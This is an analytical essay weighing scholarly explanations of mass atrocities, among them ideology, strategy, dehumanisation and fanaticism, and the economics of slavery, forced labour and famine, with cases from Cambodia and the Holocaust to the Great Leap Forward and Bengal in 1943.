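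Scholars disagree about whether race or class mattered more in the Khmer Rouge's killings. E-International Relations' *The Cambodian Genocide* describes the regime's goal as upholding a racialist ideology and consolidating power. That fits its treatment of the Vietnamese minority, since it killed nearly all who had not left. But most of the dead were ethnic Khmer whom the killers had classed as political enemies, so "politicide" describes most of the killing better than "genocide" does.

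### Killing as a strategy

The political scientist Benjamin Valentino puts much less weight on what societies believe. In *Final Solutions* (2004) he argues that a small group of leaders turns to mass killing when it seems the best available way to reach their most important goals or defeat their most dangerous enemies. They usually try something less drastic first. They need some armed men and a public that does not interfere, but not widespread hatred. An army fighting guerrillas who depend on villagers for food may attack the villagers, and a regime that wants to abolish private farming may kill farmers who resist.

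This account explains a good deal about both cases. The Nazis moved from emigration to deportation to murder as earlier plans failed, and emptying Phnom Penh dispersed a population that a small guerrilla army could hardly have controlled. It also overlaps with the rival theory. Valentino accepts that racist and communist beliefs supply some of the goals, and Leader Maynard agrees that mass killing is a means to an end. They differ over how much the circumstances explain. If Valentino is right, leaders with quite different beliefs would often kill in the same situation, whereas Leader Maynard thinks most would choose something less extreme.

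Comparing leaders who faced similar dangers but held different beliefs is more useful than finding that one leader had strategic reasons, because both theories expect him to have some. In 1915 the Ottoman government feared that its Armenian subjects would side with Russia, and it destroyed them. Leader Maynard notes that other European empires had similar fears about their minorities and did not try to annihilate them. The political scientist Scott Straus compared Rwanda and Sudan with African countries that went through serious crises without genocide, such as Côte d'Ivoire and Mali. He found that the founding stories leaders told about the nation, and whom those stories included, helped explain the difference. These comparisons favour the ideological explanation, although there are few of them and no two governments face quite the same danger.

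Some leaders also carried out killings that weakened their own side in war, which suggests that strategy was not their only motive. In November 1941 the German commissioner for the Baltic region asked Berlin whether he should kill Jews whose skills the army's workshops needed. The ministry replied that economic considerations should play no part. Two years later the SS and police, including Reserve Police Battalion 101, shot about 42,000 Jewish labourers around Lublin in two days, though many of them were working for the war effort. The SS did fear revolts after uprisings in Warsaw, Treblinka and Sobibor, which supports a strategic explanation, but the prisoners had revolted because the Germans were killing them. The Khmer Rouge purged their own eastern forces while provoking a much stronger Vietnam, which then overthrew them. This is weaker evidence, since leaders who think only about strategy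 also miscalculate.

Another test is whether killing stops when the victims give in. After the massacres of 1982, Guatemala's army offered amnesties to Maya survivors, moved many into supervised villages and conscripted the men into patrols, much as Valentino would expect. The Jews of occupied Europe had nothing to offer that would have ended the killing. Leader Maynard argues that ideology mattered even in Guatemala, because the massacres pushed many Maya into joining the guerrillas and were far from an obvious way to win. Strategy seems to explain fairly well when and where the Guatemalan army killed, but not why it treated whole communities as the enemy. The evidence favours ideology much more clearly in the case of the Holocaust.

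Leader Maynard's evidence has limits. He studies four cases in detail: Stalin's repression, the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities, Guatemala and Rwanda. All four ended in mass killing, so they cannot show how often hardline ideas don't lead to it. He also defines ideology so broadly that every political killing will involve one, so the test is whether the six ideas were influential before the violence began. He says they were, even in the Allied bombing, which he chose as a hard case. He claims to have found the most plausible explanation, not a proof.

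Statistics have not distinguished between the theories either. In *Isolating the Roles of Religion Ethnicity and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, Eswaran (2021) models atrocities as attempts to gain territory, with group identity making the atrocities worse. In data for 1800 to 2020, he finds that religion, ethnicity and political ideology are all associated with mass atrocities, religion more strongly than ethnicity. These associations would appear whether identity motivated the leaders or only helped them recruit.

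### Dehumanisation and the wish to punish

Ideology is often said to make killing possible by making the victims seem less than human. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, argue that this is true of instrumental violence but not of moral violence. In instrumental violence, the perpetrator does not especially want to hurt the victim but does so to achieve something else. *Our Enemies Are Human. That's Why We Want To Kill Them*, in Behavioral Scientist, gives the example of shooting someone to steal their money. In moral violence, the perpetrator thinks the victim deserves to be hurt. Rai and colleagues define dehumanisation narrowly, as failing to recognise that others can plan, feel pain, and love or hate.

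They ran five experiments with American internet users. In the first, the less of a mind participants saw in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals, the more they approved of using them (a correlation of −0.39 between perceived humanity and approval). In the second, the less of a mind participants saw in Iraqi civilians, the more they approved of drone strikes that killed civilians as collateral damage (−0.34). But approval of killing murderers, enemy soldiers or Islamic State terrorists was not significantly related to how much of a mind participants saw in them.

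In the third experiment, 363 people rated on a seven-point scale how willing they would be to anonymously break a stranger's thumb, either for $2 million or to punish him for recruiting poor young women into prostitution. Some read only that he was a man. Others learned that he was a 29-year-old called John who was ambitious and imaginative but also high-strung and insecure. Willingness to hurt him for money averaged 3.90 among people who knew these details and 4.64 among those who did not. When the reason was to punish him, the details made almost no difference (4.13 with them and 4.04 without).

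The last two experiments reversed the order, with people rating a stranger's mind after some of them had imagined hurting him. Those who imagined pricking his finger with a pin for $10 rated him as having less of a mind than people who had not imagined hurting him, but those who imagined doing it as a punishment did not. When the stranger was asleep, and so seemed to have less of a mind to begin with, people who imagined punishing him rated him as having more of one (3.60 out of 5, against 2.98).

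The harms in these experiments were imaginary and mostly minor, and participants earned 25 cents each. The thumb experiment, the only one to test whether dehumanising someone causes people to hurt him, is also the least convincing. The difference between its two effects was not statistically significant by the usual standard (P = 0.086), and describing someone as "a man" is far milder than calling him "vermin". Propagandists who compare people to rats also evoke disgust and danger, which the narrow definition leaves out. Rai and colleagues plausibly suggest that Nazi propaganda of this kind did more to dull the German public's sympathy than to fuel officials' hatred, but the experiments did not test this.

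The general idea fits the history, however, and it matters for predicting extreme cruelty. A man who believes he is exterminating pests has no reason to humiliate them. In March 1938 crowds in Vienna made Jews scrub the pavements on their knees, which would have been pointless if the victims could not feel shame. Threat and guilt, two of Leader Maynard's six ideas, therefore encourage different treatment of victims. People who want to remove a threat may accept any method that works, including a quick one, while those who want to punish the guilty need victims who are conscious and understand what is happening, and may want to keep them alive. Convincing people who want to punish that their victims have rich inner lives might not help at all. Belief in collective guilt is thus more worrying for the scale of suffering, even where belief in a threat causes more deaths.

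### How much killing have fanatics done?

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by David Althaus and several co-authors, tries to quantify the role of extreme beliefs in mass violence. They define fanaticism as the combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil camps, and willingness to use any means. They count 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, with 266 million deaths in total. The ten deadliest events caused 181 million of those deaths, or 68 percent. They judge that fanaticism was at least among the handful of most important causes in eight of those ten. The exceptions are King Leopold II's rule over the Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed, and the First World War, which they attribute to rivalry between great powers.

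They also divide the deaths by type of regime and, separately, by motive:

| Perpetrators | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Totalitarian regimes | 153 million | 60% |
| Authoritarian regimes | 76 million | 30% |
| Democracies | under 8 million | under 3% |
| Fanatical, under any regime | 174 million | 69% |
| Non-fanatical, under any regime | 40 million | 16% |

These percentages imply a total of about 253 million deaths, not 266 million, because the split covers only events with more than 500,000 deaths. The two motive categories add up to 85 percent, which leaves about 39 million deaths in neither. Even if fanatics caused none of those deaths, they would still be responsible for more than two-thirds of the total.

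Other choices, such as which famines to count, have larger effects. Althaus and his co-authors left out famines they considered accidental, including those that killed around 30 million people in Mao's Great Leap Forward and 25 to 30 million in British India. They included the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s on the grounds that Stalin deliberately made it worse. They say they are not historians and remain unsure about many classifications. Adding the Chinese and Indian famines, and counting Britain as a democracy at the time, would raise the democracies' share from under 3 percent to around a tenth.

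For the Taiping Rebellion and the Dungan Revolt in nineteenth-century China, by contrast, they included deaths from hunger and disease, which they estimate at about half of the total. Both events count as fanatical. They also split the Second World War into three entries, which affects how many of the worst ten are fanatical. However the events are divided, they note, the war, Stalin, Mao and the Taiping Rebellion account for a majority of the deaths. If they had adjusted for world population, the Napoleonic Wars would probably have entered the list and reduced the number of fanatical entries from eight to seven.

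The dataset is also broader than the word "atrocity" suggests, since most of those who died fighting in the First World War were armed soldiers. *Mass Atrocities and their Prevention* (Anderton and Brauer, 2019) conservatively counts about 100 million mass-atrocity deaths since 1900, and Leader Maynard puts civilian deaths in mass killings at 80 to 200 million over roughly the same period.

A bigger problem is that willingness to use any means is part of the definition of fanaticism, and committing a huge atrocity is strong evidence of such willingness. Some of the association is therefore true by definition. Althaus and his co-authors partly meet this objection by showing that Hitler, Lenin and Mao held fanatical views years before they took power. But they also estimate that 500 million to a billion people hold such views today, most of whom will never kill anyone. (Whether the type of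 regime matters once other causes are taken into account is a question for statistical tests, which this kind of tally cannot replace.)

### Killing without fanatics

In the discussion under *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one commenter objected that the Mongols wanted an empire and did not see their enemies as evil. The reply was that Genghis Khan may have believed Heaven had chosen him to rule the world, so anyone who refused to submit became an enemy. The commenter found this argument weak because the early Mongol Empire tolerated many religions. The Mongols also often spared cities that surrendered, which looks more like strategy than hatred.

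The same commenter proposed that unequal power explains more than fanaticism does, citing European colonialism as well as the Mongols. Althaus and his co-authors answered that American dominance from about 1990 to 2015 coincided with unusually few wars and atrocities, and that the outcome depends on the values of whoever holds power. This is reasonable for wars between states but less convincing for massacres, where the victims are nearly always much weaker than the killers. The Rwandan genocide also took place during those years. Their better reply is that a conqueror has no reason to want suffering for its own sake and may be willing to bargain. If so, conquerors could still kill enormous numbers of people, but they would be less likely than fanatics to make suffering the goal.

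Indonesia is a harder case for them. In October 1965, after rebel soldiers murdered six generals, the army blamed the Indonesian Communist Party. Over the following months, soldiers and civilian militias killed between 500,000 and a million people. Newspapers under army control reported that communist women had mutilated the generals, although autopsies ordered by the army's own commander found no such mutilation. Many Indonesians came to believe that they had to kill or be killed. The United States encouraged the campaign, and its diplomats gave the army lists of communist officials, but a table that assigns deaths to the regime that did the killing would not count these deaths against any democracy. An Indonesian sociologist raised the killings in the discussion as evidence that a worldview which presents itself as reasonable and universal can also support mass violence.

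Althaus and his co-authors agreed that the United States bore substantial responsibility for the killings but attributed them largely to fanatical anti-communism. They thought liberal states had betrayed their own principles. Other commenters pointed out that communists make the same excuse for Stalin. The reply was that American officials had to hide such operations from Congress and the public, and the government later released the documents, whereas one-party rule and the suppression of class enemies were part of Leninist doctrine from the beginning.

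This difference matters to some extent, but it did not protect the people on the lists, because the documents came out decades after they had died. And if anti-communism is counted as fanatical whenever a liberal state supports a massacre, the low share of deaths attributed to non-fanatics is weaker evidence than it seems. Leader Maynard, who notes that the United States heavily facilitated the killing in Indonesia, partly for ideological reasons, has a theory that explains the case more easily. It does not require anyone to have been pursuing a utopia, since the army needed only to convince enough people that their neighbours were about to murder them.

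## How much suffering comes from forcing people to work?

King Leopold, whose rule over the Congo was one of the exceptions on Althaus and his co-authors' list, wanted rubber and was not trying to destroy an enemy. In most slavery, serfdom and forced labour, the people in charge likewise wanted work done cheaply, so historians can ask how much of the suffering the work required. This matters for step 2 of the argument from precedent, because a cheaper way to produce might end only that part of the suffering.

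### Scarce workers and free land

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) points out that for most of human history, most employment relied on the threat of force. *The Causes of Slavery* (Domar, 1969) tries to explain why by looking at Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. The Muscovite state was almost constantly at war and could not support its army from taxes, so it gave its military servants land and expected them to live off the peasants who worked it. But conquests along the Volga had opened up better soil, peasants were leaving to farm it, and landlords had to compete for those who remained.

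Where land is free, a peasant can keep everything he produces on a farm of his own. An employer would have to pay him at least as much, and would have nothing left. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can never all coexist, although any two of them can. The American North had free land and free farmers, but no large class of landowners who did not work. Russia had plenty of land, and the Russian state wanted such a class, so it took away the peasants' right to leave.

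Domar acknowledged weaknesses in his theory. Free land leads to serfdom only if a government sides with the landlords, and he could not predict when it would. In England, serfdom did not return after the Black Death arrived in 1348, even though labour became very scarce. He could only suggest that the landowners were too divided to restore it.

### How threats replace wages

Acemoglu and Wolitzky built a model in which scarcity can work either way. An employer decides how much to spend on "guns", which stand for guards, patrols, friendly courts and anything else that makes leaving painful. He then offers the worker a contract. If she refuses, she suffers a punishment worth *g* before escaping to her outside option, the life she could have elsewhere, which is worth *ū*. She will therefore accept any offer worth at least *ū* − *g*. Let *a* be her effort, measured as the probability that the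 work succeeds, and *c*(*a*) what that effort costs her. The wage he must pay after a success is

*w* = (1 − *a*)*c*′(*a*) + *c*(*a*) + *ū* − *g*,

where *c*′(*a*) is the cost of slightly more effort. Every extra unit of threatened punishment lowers the wage by one unit.

The employer pays this wage only when the work succeeds. A threat that cuts the wage by $1 therefore saves him 90 cents on average if the work succeeds nine times in ten, but only 50 cents if it succeeds half the time. Because more effort makes success more likely, force saves the most money for employers who demand the most effort, so more productive employers use more of it. Slave markets thus make enslaved people worse off by moving them to more productive owners, who use more force.

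Workers with better outside options suffer less coercion because they are more expensive to satisfy. Employers therefore settle for less effort from them, and then have less to gain from threats.

When labour is scarce, less gets produced and prices rise. Each worker's effort becomes more valuable, so employers use more force, as Domar expected. But scarcity also raises wages in the towns, which gives serfs more reason to run away and leads employers to use less force. Coercion increases overall only if scarcity raises prices by more than it improves the workers' alternatives. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this is why serfdom declined in Western Europe as population fell but spread in Eastern Europe, where the main effect was probably higher farm prices.

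The theory allows for both outcomes, so data are needed to show which effect is stronger. In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie analysed 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757 and found that more land per worker meant more coercion on balance, although the effect weakened as land became more plentiful. All the villages belonged to one serf society, so differences in national politics cannot explain the result, but the study also offers little evidence about why some countries had serfdom and others did not.

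### When it pays to work people to death

The basic model treats punishment as free for the employer and leaves out the possibility that the worker dies. An owner who buys people has to consider the cost of replacing them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a planter can work a woman so hard that she dies after 5 years, or give her enough food, rest and care to keep her working for 20. The better treatment costs him £9 a year in provisions and lost output, but working her to death means buying a replacement four times as often.

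| Price of a replacement | Yearly cost if she lasts 5 years | Yearly cost if she lasts 20 years | Result of working her to death |
|---|---|---|---|
| £40 | £8 | £2 | He gains £3 a year |
| £60 | £12 | £3 | He breaks even |
| £100 | £20 | £5 | He loses £6 a year |

Charging interest at 10 percent raises the break-even price only to about £62. But a high price protects her only while she can work. Once she is too old or ill to earn her keep, the planter has no financial reason to feed her.

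Some Caribbean planters apparently calculated that it was cheaper to wear enslaved people out and buy new ones than to let them reach old age. John Newton, a slave-ship captain who became a clergyman and an abolitionist, wrote in 1788 that a planter in Antigua had told him this in 1751, and that few slaves on several estates there lived longer than nine years. This is hearsay from a campaigner, recorded 37 years later, but the population figures are consistent with it. Slave ships landed about a million Africans in Jamaica, and although traders sent some on to other colonies, only about 311,000 enslaved people lived in Jamaica when slavery ended in 1834. Ships brought fewer than 400,000 Africans to what became the United States, where the enslaved population reached almost four million by 1860.

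The price of replacements does not seem to fully explain how planters treated enslaved people. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, so planters in its colonies could no longer buy replacements from Africa. J. R. Ward, in *British West Indian Slavery, 1750–1834* (1988), found that owners had already begun to provide better food and care in the late eighteenth century, when Africans were becoming more expensive. Births then exceeded deaths in Barbados, but in Jamaica and the newer sugar colonies deaths still exceeded births in the last years of slavery.

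Sugar was part of the reason. Cane workers dug holes by hand in the heat and worked through the night at harvest. The historian Michael Tadman found that enslaved people in Louisiana's sugar districts also failed to replace their numbers, unlike those who grew cotton elsewhere in the South, though sugar planters also bought more men than women. Higher prices for enslaved people gave owners a reason to keep them alive, but owners kept growing sugar even though the work was killing them.

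### The Atlantic slave trade

The SlaveVoyages database (2008) estimates that ships left Africa with 12.52 million captives and landed 10.7 million, mainly in the Americas. The average ship took on 304 people and landed 265. About 1.8 million captives, or one in seven, did not arrive, and most of them died at sea. The database covers more than 36,000 voyages, but surviving records give the number of people taken aboard for only 8,285 of them, so the total relies heavily on inference. One higher estimate is that 15.4 million captives left Africa. Neither figure includes the people who died in raids or on the way to the African coast.

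Traders lost money whenever a captive they had paid for died, but the death rate was still around 15 percent. The captives' resistance may have done more to limit the trade. John Harris, a historian of the slave trade, writes that they rebelled on at least 10 percent of voyages. The revolts rarely succeeded, but they forced traders to hire extra sailors and made voyages more expensive, which by some estimates kept about a million people from being shipped. This fits Acemoglu and Wolitzky's result that employers use less coercion when it costs them more.

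According to Eltis's *Atlantic Cataclysm*, two-thirds of all the enslaved people in the Atlantic trade were taken to Spanish and Portuguese America. Brazil and Cuba kept importing Africans for decades after Britain stopped, so their planters could keep replacing enslaved workers who died.

### Rubber in the Congo

The people who ran the Congo Free State could force people to work without having to buy them. Leopold II of Belgium ruled the territory as a personal possession from 1885 to 1908, and in the 1890s new demand for rubber tyres made its wild rubber extremely valuable. Adam Hochschild describes the system in *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998). To meet a typical quota of three to four kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks, a man had to spend most of his time in the forest. Soldiers held women hostage until their husbands delivered the rubber, and attacked villages that fell short. Officers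 who suspected their men of wasting ammunition on hunting demanded a severed hand for each cartridge used, so soldiers who had missed or gone hunting sometimes cut hands off living people.

One company, ABIR, spent 1.35 francs to collect a kilogram of rubber and ship it to Antwerp, where the price sometimes reached 10 francs. Unlike a planter, ABIR paid nothing to replace a worker who died. Its local agents earned commission on what they collected and usually stayed only a few years. Everyone in the business also knew that plantations in Asia would eventually produce cheaper rubber, so the agents had little financial reason to preserve the vines or the people.

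Nobody took a census before the killing began, so estimates of the fall in population range from little more than one million to ten million or more. They include the effects of sleeping sickness, smallpox, hunger and a falling birth rate. The quotas caused some of the hunger and disease, because men collecting rubber could not tend their fields, and families who fled into the forest had little food or shelter.

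### The Gulag

The Soviet camps tried to combine production with punishment. In January 1950 the camps and labour colonies held about 2.5 million prisoners, and a similar number of exiles lived in "special settlements". Anne Applebaum estimates in *Gulag* (2003) that about 18 million people passed through the camps and colonies between 1930 and Stalin's death in 1953.

Camp records list between 1.5 and 1.7 million deaths for those years. In 1942, when food ran short across the country, about a quarter of camp prisoners died. Commandants often released prisoners who were about to die, which kept those deaths out of their statistics, so the recorded total is best treated as a minimum. Golfo Alexopoulos argues in *Illness and Inhumanity in Stalin's Gulag* (2017) that the real total was at least six million. Other historians, including Jeffrey Hardy, accept that such releases were common but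 think her evidence is too indirect to support so high a figure.

The Soviet labor camps probably lost money for the state. Studies in *The Economics of Forced Labor* (2003), edited by Paul Gregory and Valery Lazarev, describe prisoners who produced far less than free workers and needed many guards. Camp officials tied rations to output, so a prisoner who missed his quota received less food and was weaker the next day. A private owner would have lost money as his workers weakened, but a camp commandant could expect the courts to send him more prisoners.

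The camp system made some economic sense, because few free workers would have gone to mine gold in Kolyma or nickel in Norilsk without very high wages, which the state avoided paying. But the state also wasted labour by sending engineers to cut timber and putting prisoners to work on an Arctic railway that it abandoned in 1953. Within weeks of Stalin's death, his security chief Lavrentiy Beria cancelled many of the large projects and arranged an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million people. Senior officials had evidently understood for some time that the camps were wasteful, but waited until Stalin was gone to act.

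### Nazi forced labour

Mark Spoerer and Jochen Fleischhacker estimated in 2002 that about 13.5 million foreigners worked in Germany during the Second World War, about 12 million of them by force, and that about 2.5 million died. By the summer of 1944, foreigners made up roughly a quarter of the workforce.

Nazi leaders wanted this labour but also wanted many of the labourers dead. By February 1942 the German army had let about two million captured Soviet soldiers die, mostly of hunger, cold and disease. That month a senior labour official, Werner Mansfeld, complained that 3.9 million Soviet prisoners had been available and only 1.1 million were left. In 1943 the SS chose killing over labour when it shot the Jewish labourers around Lublin.

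Private firms had little reason to keep prisoners alive because they rented them by the day. Unlike a slaveholder, who lost what he had paid for a worker if he killed him, a firm lost almost nothing when a prisoner died. The chemical company IG Farben paid the SS three or four marks a day for each prisoner at its factory near Auschwitz. It could send back prisoners who were too weak to work and ask for others. The SS usually murdered those who were sent back.

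In December 1942, with the war going badly, the SS ordered camp doctors to reduce the death rate because it needed workers. Oswald Pohl, who ran the camps' economic administration, later reported that monthly deaths among registered prisoners had fallen from about 10 percent to about 2 percent by August 1943. Pohl had an interest in impressing Himmler, though, and his figures left out the Jews whom the SS murdered on arrival. The SS could also lower the reported death rate by sending sick prisoners elsewhere to die. Even so, his report is unusually direct evidence that much of the killing did not help production, because it suggests that the SS could prevent most of the deaths when it wanted workers.

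### How much of the cruelty did the work require?

Historians' argument about forced labour in the American South has centred on whipping. In *Time on the Cross* (1974), Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman claimed that planters relied on rewards more than historians had thought. They calculated that slave agriculture produced about 35 percent more than Northern family farming from the same land, labour and capital. Their main evidence about whipping was a list kept by Bennet Barrow, a Louisiana cotton planter, which recorded 160 whippings in about two years. They presented this as an average of 0.7 whippings per worker per year.

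Herbert Gutman replied in *Slavery and the Numbers Game* (1975) that the same list amounted to a whipping every four and a half days. He also showed that Fogel and Engerman had overestimated how many people Barrow owned. Gutman's way of counting is more informative about fear, because an enslaved woman who knew that Barrow had whipped a neighbour that week would work under threat even in a year when he did not whip her.

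Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model supports him. In it, the threat of force makes people accept the work, and an employer who could observe effort perfectly would never need to punish anyone. A low number of whippings could therefore mean that the owner was mild or that workers were too frightened to disobey. An employer who sees only results also punishes people who worked hard but were unlucky, because otherwise the threat would lose its force. The system therefore requires some undeserved punishment, even if nobody enjoys inflicting it.

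Economic historians also attacked the 35 percent figure. Gavin Wright pointed out that it came from the 1860 census, which recorded an exceptionally good cotton crop at a time of strong demand, so it partly measured the value of cotton. But force clearly did make people work more. Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch, in *One Kind of Freedom* (1977), estimated that hours worked per person in the rural black population fell by 28 to 37 percent after emancipation. Freed families kept women and children out of the fields when they could, and most refused to work in gangs. High output under slavery is therefore compatible with great cruelty, and partly reflects how much rest and family life the owners took away.

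A more recent dispute is about why the amount of cotton a person picked in a day rose about fourfold between 1801 and 1862. Edward Baptist, in *The Half Has Never Been Told* (2014), attributed the increase to torture: overseers set each picker a quota, whipped those who missed it and then raised it. Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, who had collected the picking records from plantation books, attributed most of it to new varieties of cotton that were easier to pick. Their explanation of the growth is better, because planters were already using the whip in 1801. But the whip may still have had an effect, since planters could use it to enforce the higher quotas that the new plants made possible. Nobody has measured how much less people would have picked without the whip.

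Some cruelty went beyond what was needed to make people work. Thomas Thistlewood, an overseer in Jamaica, recorded in his diary in the 1750s that he made one enslaved man defecate in another's mouth and then gagged the victim for hours. He was punishing people for running away or eating sugar cane, so he may have seen this as deterrence, but flogging, which he often ordered, would have served that purpose. Cutting off rubber collectors' hands was also more than the work required, since it left them less able to collect rubber.

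The rest was "necessary" only for planters to keep as much of the cotton's value as they did. By 1880 the South was growing more cotton without slavery than it had before the Civil War, although debt and discriminatory laws still kept many black farmers from leaving. An owner who can pay wages and still make a profit uses violence to keep more of the money. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude more generally that coercion always reduces total welfare, because it is an inefficient way of transferring wealth from workers to employers.

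### Forced labour today

The standard legal definition of forced labour covers any work that a person has not volunteered for and does under threat of a penalty. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the human rights group Walk Free and the International Organization for Migration (IOM) estimate that 28 million people were in forced labour in 2021, including 3.3 million children, and that another 22 million were in forced marriages (IOM, *50 Million People Worldwide in Modern Slavery*). This is their latest global estimate, and Walk Free's *Global findings* still used the 2021 data in November 2026.

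States imposed 14 percent of the forced labour. Private employers and traffickers imposed the other 86 percent, with 63 percent of the total in industries such as farming, construction and domestic work, and 23 percent in commercial sexual exploitation. The modern estimate can't be compared directly with the figures for the Atlantic trade, because it counts people held at one time, while those figures count everyone shipped over more than three centuries. The modern estimate also includes many situations, such as debt bondage, that differ from hereditary slavery.

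The UN's *ILO / Forced Labour Report* (2024) estimates that private forced labour brings in $236 billion a year in illegal profits, or about $10,000 per victim. The data are from 2021, according to CTV News. Sexual exploitation accounts for 27 percent of the victims and 73 percent of the profits, which is roughly $27,000 a year for each person in sexual exploitation and less than $4,000 for each of the others.

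Cheaper machines could therefore free some of these people much more easily than others. An employer who makes under $4,000 a year from a farm worker might replace the worker with a machine that did the job slightly better. Traffickers in the sex trade make about seven times as much from each victim, and many of their customers pay for access to a human being.

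## How do millions suffer when no one wants them to?

Traffickers and planters have to deal with the people they harm, but far more people have died because of decisions by officials who never met them and wanted something else, such as steel or rice for an army. Baumann describes two sorts of people behind such suffering. Some do not care about it, and others would prefer to avoid it but will not make the sacrifices required. People often use "indifference" for both attitudes, and also for ignorance of the suffering.

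These causes have different remedies. An official who does not know that people are starving may act once somebody tells him. If he knows but cares much more about his other aims, more information will not help. Or he may know, and even mind, but would lose his job if he stopped. He would then need different orders or a different employer. All three causes contributed to the deadliest famine on record.

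### The Great Leap famine

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China and raise its harvests within a few years. The state controlled nearly all grain and stopped peasants from moving. Tens of millions of people died in the famine of 1959 to 1961, most of them in the countryside. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) gives a range of 16.5 to 45 million deaths. *Great Leap into Famine* (Ó Gráda, 2011) rejects the highest figure because it assumes an implausibly low death rate in normal times, and puts specialist demographers' estimates at 18 to 32.5 million.

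The harvest fell by about 13 percent in 1959, and the state took a larger share than before. Even so, Meng and colleagues calculate that the countryside kept enough grain for 2,329 calories per person per day. They estimate that people needed 1,871 calories for heavy labour and healthy children, and 804 for survival. The 804 figure seems very low, but the average was also above 1,871. If the harvest figures are right, people starved because some villages had far less grain than others.

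Planners set each area's quota in advance from output figures often two or more years old. They aimed to take nearly everything beyond what villagers needed for food and seed, so fertile areas had to give up a larger share. Meng and colleagues illustrate the result with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tonnes of grain. In this example, the planners expect a poor harvest one year in five and set the quotas so that everyone gets the same amount on average.

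| Tonnes of grain | Fertile region | Less fertile region | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Fixed quota | gives 106 | gives 29 | receives 134 |
| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Poor harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Left to eat in a poor year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In the poor year the country grows 336 tonnes and needs 300, yet people in the fertile region go hungry. Their harvest has fallen by 50 tonnes and the neighbouring region's by 34, but neither region's quota has changed.

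Something similar seems to have happened in China. During the famine, death rates across 19 provinces were higher where farms produced more grain per head, but this was not true in other years. Because officials had falsified harvest reports, Meng and colleagues estimated output from weather, land and population. They roughly calculate that the rigid quotas account for 32 to 43 percent of the famine deaths.

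Ó Gráda, using official harvest data, found instead that the poorest regions and those where the harvest fell furthest suffered most. The two results conflict less than they seem to, since a poor province can still grow a lot of grain per head, and both link deaths to the size of the shortfall. His more serious objection is that the official figures may be inflated or refer to unhusked grain, in which case the countryside had much less to spare than Meng and colleagues think.

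A political purge may help explain why local officials kept collecting grain from people who were visibly starving, which rigid quotas do not explain. In 1957 and 1958, the Communist Party branded nearly half a million people, many of them government employees, as "rightists" and sent them to labour camps and collective farms. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) compared about 1,400 counties and found that where the purge had claimed more victims, the officials who escaped it exaggerated harvests more and took more grain, and more people died. Counties that the Communists happened to occupy slightly later in the civil war had harsher purges and higher famine mortality, which suggests that the purge itself contributed to the deaths.

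Nationally, officials overstated the 1958 harvest by 88 percent. When villages could not deliver the invented surplus, officials accused farmers of hiding it and ransacked their homes. Ambition had a similar effect to fear. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, found that provincial leaders who ranked just below full membership of the party's Central Committee, and so had a promotion to win, collected more grain than those just above the line. (An earlier study of the same question by Kung and a co-author is best ignored, since the journal's editors warned in American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023) that errors may make its core findings unreliable.)

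Historians disagree about how much Mao knew. Ó Gráda thinks the leadership grasped the scale of the disaster late. Mao was visibly shaken by reports from one prefecture in October 1960, and his deputy Liu Shaoqi understood what had happened only after visiting his home village. Ó Gráda calls this "culpable ignorance" and distinguishes it from starving people knowingly. Dikötter argues in *Key Arguments*, a summary of his book on the famine, that the party usually knew very well that it was starving people. He quotes Mao telling a meeting in March 1959 that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Other historians read this as a figure of speech about cutting the number of industrial projects.

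The sequence of events is better evidence than the quotation. *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (Bernstein, 2006) shows that in late 1958 Mao condemned the overwork and hunger that had already killed peasants. In July 1959 his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Leap. Mao responded with a new campaign against "rightists" and revived the policies he had condemned. He may not have known in early 1960 how many people were dying, but he knew what these policies had done the first time, and he had made it dangerous to tell him. If he didn't know, it was largely because he gave so little weight to the peasants' lives.

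Relief was possible. In 1961 the government sent large amounts of grain to the countryside. Meng and colleagues report that it used up 30 million tonnes of reserves, enough by their calorie figures to feed about 150 million people for a year.

### Bengal in 1943

The Bengal famine happened under a colonial government that left most of the rice trade to merchants. History Ireland's *Demographic crisis* puts the deaths at over two million. Japan had conquered Burma, which had exported rice to Bengal, and wartime spending was driving up prices. Farm labourers and fishermen could no longer afford to eat, while workers in Calcutta's war industries got subsidised rice.

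In January 1943 the viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, reported telling Bengal's premier that he must send more rice to Ceylon "even if Bengal itself went short". Ó Gráda's *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’* opens with this letter and adds that the authorities blamed hoarding. The economist Amartya Sen, who saw the Bengal famine as a child, later argued that there was enough food but that panic and speculation had made it too expensive for the poor to afford. Ó Gráda disagrees and, in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *The causes of the Bengal famine* (2015) quotes, mainly blames a "lack of political will to divert foodstuffs from the war effort". On that view, the government knew about the shortage but gave the war priority.

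Bengal's victims differed from China's. They starved because they could not pay for food, and Meng and colleagues would expect that mechanism to cause the worst hunger in less productive areas. But both governments gave priority to cities and to the industries they valued most. In August 1943 *The Statesman*, a British-owned newspaper in Calcutta, printed photographs of the dying. The photographs made headlines abroad and helped push the government to provide more relief.

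### Sen's claim about democracy

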